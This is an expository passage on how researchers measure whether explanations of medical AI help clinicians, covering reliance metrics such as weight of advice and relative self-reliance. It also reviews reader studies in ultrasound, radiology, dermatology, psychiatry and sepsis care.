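Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies in healthcare and found that understanding was the property measured most often. It was measured in 33 studies, and trust in about 30. But 17 of the 33 relied only on users' own reports of how well they understood, and just two used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. Most teams wrote their own questions and almost none reused one from an earlier study, so their results are hard to compare.

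The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study, experts could easily pick out the major and minor factors on a chart but did not understand how the model behaved.

A simulatability test checks whether users can predict the model's output. One way to run it has three steps:

1. Two groups of clinicians study the same patients and the model's score for each. Only one group sees explanations.
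2. Both groups receive new patients without scores or explanations, and predict what the model will say.
3. The researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual scores, whether or not the scores are right.

If the group that saw explanations predicts better, it has learned something about the model from them. Researchers can also change one value in a patient's record and ask participants how the score will change, much as Wang and Yin did in the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite.

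The results depend heavily on which patients the test includes. If the model is usually right, a good doctor can predict its scores from her own medical knowledge without having learned anything about it. If it labels 90% of patients as low risk, somebody who always guesses "low" will predict its label correctly 90% of the time. A better test would include patients like the woman whose lactate rose because of a seizure. A doctor who has learned how heavily the model weighs lactate should predict a high sepsis score for this patient, even though the doctor doesn't suspect sepsis.

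Explanations can also reveal the answer. Anyone who sees a SHAP chart during the test can work out the prediction by adding up the bars, so the second step leaves the explanations out.

Predicting a model's output is useful only if it helps a doctor decide when to follow the model. Schemmer and colleagues cite a study in which people who learned to predict an AI's behaviour also relied on it more appropriately. But a doctor could correctly predict every score the model gives and still not know which scores are wrong.

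### How far advice moves a decision

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's. The switching rate covers only cases in which the user disagreed with the model at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the two as follows:

agreement rate = decisions that match the model / all decisions

switching rate = decisions switched to match the model / decisions that differed from it at first

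Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients and agrees with the model about 70 of them before she sees its advice. She then switches to its answer for 12 of the other 30. Her final agreement rate is 82%, but she reached 70 of those 82 answers without the model's advice. Her switching rate of 40% is a better measure of the model's influence.

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved. Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 200 days old. The model's estimate is 220 days, and she changes hers to 215. Her weight of advice (WoA) is:

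WoA = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model estimate) = (200 − 215) / (200 − 220) = 0.75

She has moved three-quarters of the way from her first estimate to the model's, which gives a value of 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she had not moved, and 1 that she had adopted the model's estimate. A value above 1 would mean she had gone past it, and a value below 0 that she had moved away from it.

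The formula can give misleading results when the first estimate is already close to the model's. If the sonographer said 200 days, the model said 201 and she then settled on 203, her weight of advice would be 3, although she had changed her estimate by only three days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the first estimate and the model's were less than a week apart. Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. If one clinician always ignores the model and another always copies it, their average is 0.5, the same as for two clinicians who always move halfway to the model's estimate.

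Some of the shift toward the model's estimate may have nothing to do with its advice. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and an unusually high or low first estimate is likely to be followed by one nearer the average. If the model's estimate is also near the average, the second answer will be closer to it even if the clinician ignored the advice. A control group that made both estimates without advice would show how much of this shift to expect.

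### When following the model is a mistake

None of these measures depends on whether the model was right. Nicolson and colleagues address this by checking two things for each estimate. The clinician relied on the model if their second estimate was closer to the model's than their first was. The model was better if its estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate.

| | Model was better than the first estimate | Model was not better |
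|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved closer to the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician did not move closer | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the fetus was 205 days old. The sonographer's first estimate of 200 days was off by 5 days and the model's estimate of 220 was off by 15, so she should have kept her own. Instead she moved to 215 and doubled her error to 10 days. She over-relied on the model, and her weight of advice was 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if the fetus had been 218 days old, although the same move would then have cut her error from 18 days to 3.

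| True age | Error of first estimate | Error of model | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 days | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.75 | Over-reliance |
| 209 days | 9 | 11 | 6 | 0.75 | Over-reliance |
| 218 days | 18 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | Appropriate reliance |

A rise in trust or in weight of advice therefore does not by itself show that an explanation helped. For example, the sonographer might move only halfway, to 210 days, without an explanation, but go to 215 after seeing a convincing heatmap. If the true age was 205 days, the heatmap raised her error from 5 days to 10, but a study that measured only her trust and weight of advice might report that the explanation had worked.

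The row for 209 days shows a limit of the definition. The sonographer's first estimate was slightly better than the model's, so her move towards the model's estimate counts as over-reliance. But the true value lay between the two, and her second estimate was better than either. Nicolson and colleagues say explicitly that they are judging whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The definition also ignores the size of the shift, so moving one day towards a worse estimate counts as much as moving 15. Researchers need to report the clinicians' average error as well.

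Clinicians also can't know the correct answer when they decide whether to follow an AI. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy is to always follow it if it is better than the clinician on average, and never if it is worse. A sonographer who always followed a better model would still be counted as over-relying on it whenever it did worse than she had. Some over-reliance is then unavoidable. An explanation can reduce it only if the errors come with a sign that clinicians can recognise, such as a heatmap over the wrong part of the head.

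### Measures for right-or-wrong decisions

Many medical decisions are not numbers on a scale. A doctor either diagnoses sepsis or doesn't, and she can't move three-quarters of the way to the model's answer. For such tasks, Schemmer and colleagues use two measures, which both cover only cases where the first decision and the advice differed in correctness:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switched to the right answer / cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

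relative self-reliance = cases in which the user kept the right answer / cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

A low value of the first measure means under-reliance, and a low value of the second means over-reliance. In an invented example, a doctor and a sepsis model disagree about 30 patients, and the model is right about 20.

| | Relative AI reliance (20 patients) | Relative self-reliance (10 patients) | Right final decisions |
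|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 19 of 30 |
| With explanations | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 20 of 30 |

The explanations have made her follow more of the model's advice, both good and bad, without helping her tell the two apart. Her accuracy rises slightly only because the model is right more often than she is in these cases. If she and the model had each been right about 15 of the 30 patients, the same percentages would have given about 19.5 right decisions without explanations and 18 with them.

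Experiments have found this pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than lists of influential features did, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the drop in relative self-reliance could be anywhere between 1% and 25%.

A single figure for appropriate reliance can hide how often people correct the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions that explanations did not help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

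Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, but this change was not significant. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

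These measures require many cases. If a doctor and a model are each right about 90% of patients and their errors are unrelated, the doctor will be wrong and the model right for only about 9 patients in 100, and the reverse will be true for another 9. Researchers can deliberately include more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which their AI was right only half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%. Results from such a sample show how people respond to errors, but not how accurate they would be with the system in ordinary use.

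The measures also leave out cases in which the user and the AI start with the same answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used an older definition that includes these cases. Under that definition, a doctor who misses a case of sepsis that the model also misses counts as over-relying on it, even if its advice did not change her answer. Excluding her case is fairer, but it hides the danger that the model's agreement stopped her from ordering another test.

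Twenty of the 22 studies asked people to decide before they saw the advice and then let them revise. Researchers need that first decision to calculate most of these measures, but Cinà and colleagues suggest that asking for it may reduce over-reliance. On a ward, a sepsis alert often comes before the doctor has formed an opinion, so over-reliance could be worse there than in the experiments. Participants in 20 of the studies had no relevant expertise, and their habits may differ from those of clinicians.

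The meaning of "reliance" can differ between papers, so it needs checking in each one. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count only two healthcare studies that measured reliance, but they define it as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classify changes in users' decisions as "explanation power", which 15 studies measured. Counting only the two reliance studies would therefore understate how often researchers have measured behaviour.

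### Whether clinicians look at the explanation

Two clinicians can have the same weight of advice even if one studies the explanation and the other never looks at it. Some clinicians may skip the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which doctors and pharmacists made decisions without fully engaging with the explanations, because these seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant, or took too long to read.

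An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers mark the area that contains the explanation and record whether the clinician's gaze rests there, for how long, and whether this happens before or after she decides. A clinician who looks only afterwards can't have used the explanation to reach her decision. But a long look may mean that she is interested or confused, and eye tracking can't show whether she read the explanation correctly.

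Response time is easier to record but harder to interpret. The clinicians in the ultrasound experiment took an average of 17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds when they also had explanations. Because the difference was not significant, Nicolson and colleagues conclude that explanations did not slow the clinicians down. But the times would look much the same whether the clinicians absorbed the explanations quickly or barely glanced at them. They were also doing the task for the third time, and practice may have offset the time they spent on the explanations.

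Developers can put the explanation behind a button and log who opens it, although this may itself reduce use. A log would also help researchers interpret the reliance figures. One clinician in the ultrasound study wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, which they left hidden. For any image where that happened, a weight of advice would measure the influence of advice the clinician had never seen.

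## Experiments with explanations of medical images

Researchers mostly test AI for medical images in reader studies, experiments in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without the aid being tested. These studies usually compare clinicians working alone with clinicians helped by AI. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found 87 studies that made this comparison, 76 of which reported positive results.

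Comparing how clinicians perform with and without an AI can't show whether its explanations help, because clinicians receive the AI's answer at the same time. Novak and colleagues (2026) tested software that lists the abnormalities on a head scan and marks them with an overlay. Clinicians found more of the critical abnormalities with the software, but they also raised more false alarms. Either change could have come from the list rather than the overlay.

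To measure the effect of an explanation separately, researchers need a group or a round in which clinicians see only the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study that did this with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The map added 0.8 points, which could be chance. Without the prediction-only comparison, the researchers might have credited the map with the full six-point gain over unaided accuracy.

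The test also needs cases where the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A test with only correct suggestions would not have revealed this deference. It also could not show whether an explanation helps radiologists judge suggestions or only makes them defer more.

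*Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject wrong advice on chest X-rays, whether they thought it came from an AI or from a colleague.

### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

The ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues tested the AI's answer with and without an explanation, using a model that made real errors. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, estimated the age of fetuses from 65 images of the head. They did this three times, at least 24 hours apart, first with only the image, then with the model's estimate added, and finally with an explanation as well.

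The explanation was example-based. The model compares parts of the new image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and bases its estimate on the ages of the fetuses in similar prototypes. The screen showed the best matches, with boxes and heatmaps marking the areas the model had matched. On average, four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning.

| | Image alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
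|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimate clearly helped the clinicians. The further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The ten clinicians' individual changes are compatible with an average effect anywhere from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days.

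On its own, the model was off by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it than they did at any stage. They had some reason to copy it, since sonographers normally measure structures such as the head and look up the result on a growth chart, and are not trained to judge age by eye. An explanation could have helped just by persuading them to follow the model more often. But their average weight of advice rose only from 0.65 to 0.71, which was not significant. In the last round, they ignored model estimates that were better than their own about twice as often as they followed ones that were worse.

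Clinicians reacted very differently. Six made smaller errors with explanations and four made larger ones. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician wrote that seeing which area the model was using improved their trust and understanding. The clinician who lost interest and left the predictions hidden had agreed with the model 97% of the time before the explanations appeared. Afterwards, their agreement fell to 69% and their average error grew by 4.4 days.

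One clinician commented that they could not understand why some explanations related to fetuses of completely different ages. Another wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", because a box might mark the back of the skull in one picture and the forehead in another. A third did not find the explanations particularly useful and said they needed no explanation beyond proof of the algorithm's accuracy.

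Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve with them, so Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people knew whether the explanations were helping them. The correlation was strong (0.74) but based on only ten people. A hospital also couldn't use it to decide in advance who should see explanations, because nothing the clinicians reported before the last round, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

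The clinicians' confidence rose slightly but significantly when they saw explanations, while their trust did not. Their willingness to use such algorithms in their own practice fell over the study, from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5. Because everyone did the rounds in the same order, practice may account for some of the gain in confidence and accuracy. Using separate groups would have avoided this, but ten participants were too few to split.

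### Chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. They randomly split the radiologists into two groups, one that saw only the AI's score and one that also saw a heatmap. The group with heatmaps did better by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a parallel experiment, factory workers checking circuit boards for faults did better by 7.7 points with heatmaps.

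The AI recognised five of the seven X-rays with a lesion and raised three false alarms among the other 43. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, so a heatmap gave the radiologists a place to check. They could enlarge any part of the image and were qualified to judge what they found there. Only seven images had lesions, so the result depends heavily on how well the heatmaps happened to work on a few X-rays. The study also had no group without AI, so it shows that heatmaps improved on the score alone, but not that either kind of help was better than none.

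*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The 222 participants each diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which sometimes came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the finding was. The analysis covered six of the patients.

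The marks raised accuracy by 5.66% among the non-radiologists and by 3.41% among the radiologists. Only the non-radiologists' gain was significant, and the paper's title reflects this. But the two gains are fairly close, and the main analysis did not test whether they differed. The non-radiologists also rated advice with marks slightly higher, by 0.24 points out of 7. The marks had little effect on either group's confidence.

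All the advice in that experiment was correct. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians and included wrong advice. A local explanation marked the relevant area on the patient's own X-ray, and a global one used comparisons with images from the AI's training data to show how it reached its diagnoses.

| | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
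|---|---|---|
| AI advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, local explanations helped physicians more than the other kind did, and physicians spent less time considering the advice. Neither kind protected physicians when the AI was wrong. Physicians also agreed more quickly with advice that came with a local explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. The experiment didn't compare either kind with unexplained advice, so it can't show whether either made wrong advice more persuasive.

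In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Participants saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease.

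| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage. This is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model from its heatmap, because the researchers had made the bias fairly easy to spot. Heatmaps in a hospital might be much harder to interpret, especially if the model relied on something inside the lungs that happened to be common among older patients. However, each participant reviewed only a few cases, and most did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might have helped them.

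### Moles and rashes

An explanation may work better if it uses concepts clinicians already use. To build such an explanation, Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 close-up images of moles and melanomas. Their AI looks for recognised features of melanoma and diagnoses the disease if it finds at least two. The explanation names the features in words and outlines them on the image.

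In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed medical images first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. The explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses, but clinicians were no more accurate than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda et al., 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI alone and 82.7% with explanations. As in the ultrasound study, explanations helped some clinicians and hindered others, with 34 dermatologists performing better, 20 worse and 22 the same. The preprint reports no correlation between dermatologists' experience and how much they improved.

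A larger experiment, led by researchers at MIT and Columbia University, compared several forms of explanation. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, after a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first part, 623 members of the public decided whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians named the three most likely diagnoses for images of skin disease, choosing from hundreds of conditions. Each participant judged 12 images, and the AI was correct on about 80% of them.

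The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations, but a different model made the predictions, so there was no basis for expecting the explanations to reflect how that model reached them.

For the public, the written reasons made both good and bad advice more powerful:

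| Change in the public's accuracy | Prediction alone | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the supporting text described the mole's two halves as not matching. This description was reasonable, but it was misleading as a reason for the diagnosis.

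The physicians reacted differently. Unaided, their first choice of diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. This rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the gap could easily be due to chance, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making* (2026) noted that it was not significant. With written reasons, physicians' confidence did more closely match whether they were right.

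When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any form of explanation. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and Xu suggested in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts check an explanation against what they already know. That may be true, but accuracy started near 11.5%, so it couldn't fall very far. Copying the AI's wrong answer doesn't lower a physician's accuracy if the physician would have been wrong anyway.

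Better evidence is that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. But the measure of deference partly reflects a lack of skill, because the researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Without seeing the AI's advice, someone who gets 11.5% of such images right would miss all of them about 70% to 80% of the time. The measure's dependence on skill also helps explain why the "deferential" participants had done worse unaided.

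### Deciding before seeing the AI

Xu and colleagues also had half the participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's first. Among physicians who received written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for either physicians or the public.

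*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds, then reduced its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. An AI that is never right is an extreme test, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. But the result suggests that deciding first is not a dependable safeguard, especially for clinicians whose first judgement is unreliable.

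### Bleeding in the brain

Most warnings about explanations concern over-reliance on AI, but under-reliance also reduces accuracy. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an economics working paper, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and so missed potential gains. A study of head scans published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026 examined whether explanations could help correct this under-reliance.

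An earlier account of the same study, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), describes its design. The 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 patients. They reviewed every patient in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The researchers randomised the order, which avoids the practice problem in the ultrasound study. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

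Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations made such rejections less common and improved accuracy, particularly for difficult cases with bleeding. Perhaps unsure doctors looked at the marked spot and saw faint blood they had missed.

The comparison between the two kinds of error depends partly on how often the AI is right. The AI made 40 correct predictions and ten wrong ones, so participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. This ratio would be lower with a less accurate AI.

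Yesil's headline result is that correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. For a clinician who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, this would mean about 88%. The figure combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction. Participants, especially less experienced ones, rated the advice as more useful with annotations, but correct advice with annotations did not make them significantly faster than working unaided.

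### Why some explanations helped

These experiments look more contradictory than they are when they are sorted into successes and failures. The table shows how much the explanation added compared with the AI's answer alone.

| Experiment | Task | Explanation | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Lung lesions | Heatmap | +4.7 points |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | Melanoma | Recognised features | +2.8 points |
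| Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, non-radiologists | Chest X-rays, correct advice only | Mark on the image | +5.7% |
| Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, radiologists | Chest X-rays, correct advice only | Mark on the image | +3.4%, not significant |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Cause of breathing failure | Heatmap | +1.5 points, not significant |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Cause of breathing failure | Heatmap | +2.3 points, not significant |
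| Study of 35 neurosurgeons | Brain MRI | Saliency map | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Age of a fetus | Parts of past images | 1.4 days less error, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Skin disease | Written reasons | −8.1 points, not significant |

Most estimates are small and positive, and several experiments were too small to detect a gain of a few points, but the differences between tasks still seem meaningful. The clearest gains came when the explanation pointed to something a clinician could confirm by looking, such as a lung lesion or a recognised feature of melanoma. The head scans fit this pattern too. Fetal age, by contrast, has no single visible sign, so a sonographer could agree that two patches of skull looked alike and still not know how old the fetus was.

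This may also be why the form of an explanation matters. Prinster and colleagues' local explanations pointed to the finding on the patient's own image, while their global explanations required physicians to compare that image with others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared three forms of explanation for judging how far a cancer had spread. In interviews, radiologists most trusted the form that followed clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. An abstract display often undermined their trust. The third form let them check individual lesions but did not give enough reasons for the stage.

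Explanations in a familiar format can still mislead doctors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations from language models affect radiology diagnoses. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the results, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best performance. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors often use, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

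Expertise seems to affect how well clinicians resist wrong AI advice more than how much they benefit from explanations. Experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones when given wrong suggestions about mammograms, though still far from well, and the physicians in the dermatology experiment seemed to defer to the AI less than the students did. The evidence that beginners gain more from explanations is weaker. The X-ray experiment showed only a slightly larger gain for non-radiologists, and dermatologists' gains were unrelated to their experience.

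The accuracy of the model can decide whether a persuasive explanation is good or bad on balance. If the AI is right for a share *a* of cases, the average effect of its advice is:

average effect = a × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong)

In the dermatology experiment, the AI was right about ten of every 12 images shown to members of the public. At that accuracy, its predictions produced an average gain of about 7.7 points with written reasons and 4.8 points without them. The reasons increased the gain by 4.8 points when the AI was right and increased the loss by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, the reasons would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

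People might limit the harm by no longer following a model that had become so unreliable, but they would first have to notice the change. In the heart-sound experiment that Neely describes, only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

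## Experiments with explanations of risk scores and treatment advice

When a heatmap marks a spot on an X-ray, a doctor can look there and judge whether she sees a lesion. Explanations of risk scores give her less to check. If a SHAP chart attributes most of a sepsis score to lactate, she can confirm that the lactate is high, but not that the model gave it the right weight. Treatment advice is even harder to check, because experts often disagree about the best choice. Some researchers therefore ask a panel of specialists to define the right answer, and some write cases that contain a deliberate error. Others record only how much the advice changes clinicians' decisions, without measuring accuracy.

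### Wrong advice with an explanation attached

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without help and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, eight of them good and four poor. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had already rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

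Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or with experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The researchers also included a placebo, an uninformative sentence about diagnostic codes, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation had an effect.

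| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.36. Good advice did not raise this significantly, while poor advice lowered it to 0.30. There were two good recommendations for every poor one, so the two effects cancelled out and their overall average with advice was again 0.36. They would have scored 0.67 by always accepting the recommendation.

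Poor advice lowered scores the most when it came with a list of features, and this was the only combination that was significantly worse than no advice. But that comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. Adding the list to poor advice lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.26, which was not a significant difference. So in this experiment, listing features did not protect clinicians from bad recommendations, and there is only weak evidence that it made them more vulnerable. With poor advice, scores were highest when the explanation was a set of rules of thumb. This would make sense if it held up in a larger study, because a rule about which drugs to avoid in heart disease could reveal that a recommendation was bad, whereas a list of features could not.

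Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model. This stopped clinicians from forming a general view of the model's accuracy, but it also removed a protection they would have on a ward, where they could learn from experience when a familiar system tends to be wrong.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested errors caused by a real model's limits. The model, CORONET, helps staff decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients with the score alone. They then judged five more with the score, a plot showing where the patient fell among earlier patients, and a SHAP bar chart.

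Each set of five included one patient whom CORONET would wrongly recommend sending home, because its recommendations are based only on how severe the COVID-19 is. One of these patients had failing kidneys three days after chemotherapy because dying cancer cells were releasing their contents into the blood. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong recommendation that came with the score alone, and 11 followed the one that came with explanations.

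Wysocki and colleagues list reduced automation bias among the benefits of explanations, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cases with and without explanations was four people, the two errors being compared involved different patients, and everyone saw the explained cases last. Even with explanations, almost half the participants would have discharged a patient who needed to be in hospital.

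The SHAP chart could not have revealed the problem directly, because it has no bar for an emergency that the model ignores, so a doctor would have to notice that it was missing. Most participants (78%) found the chart easy to interpret, but 57% said their understanding of when and why the model was wrong had not changed, and 17% said it had got worse. An on-screen warning that the score does not cover cancer emergencies would have addressed the error more directly than any explanation of the score.

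The explanations may also have made it easier to agree without thinking. Participants who followed the recommendation took a median of 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with explanations. Those who went against it took 61 seconds with the score alone and 84 seconds with explanations, although this increase was not significant. Perhaps participants stopped reading the chart once it matched their view and studied it only when it did not. Practice could also explain the faster agreement, since participants saw the cases with explanations second.

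Orlowska's thesis on another model for COVID-19 admissions found that clinicians followed 86% of the predictions they saw with explanations, although only half the predictions were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least about 72% of the wrong ones. There was no comparison group that saw the same predictions without explanations, so we cannot tell how much of this over-reliance came from the explanations. The published study from the same project, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, had only ten participants.

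### Whether explanations change doses

Sepsis treatment is a hard test for explanations because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI suggested, or those suggested doses with a list of the variables that most influenced the model. The suggestions came from the AI Clinician, the model that Sivaraman and colleagues used in their think-aloud study.

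The researchers then measured how far the doses differed from those that doctors chose for the same patient without extra information.

| Extra information | Shift in fluids (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70, not significant | 0.04, not significant |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

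The AI's advice changed the doses doctors chose, but adding an explanation did not change them further. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The advice alone may already have changed the doses as much as doctors were willing to accept. Some doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Others may have tired of making repeated decisions and decided early whether to use the explanations at all.

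The experiment measured influence, so it can't show that the explanations were useless. A good explanation might persuade one doctor to follow sound advice and another to reject unsound advice, and the average dose might hardly change. To test for this, researchers need to give doctors advice that is clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

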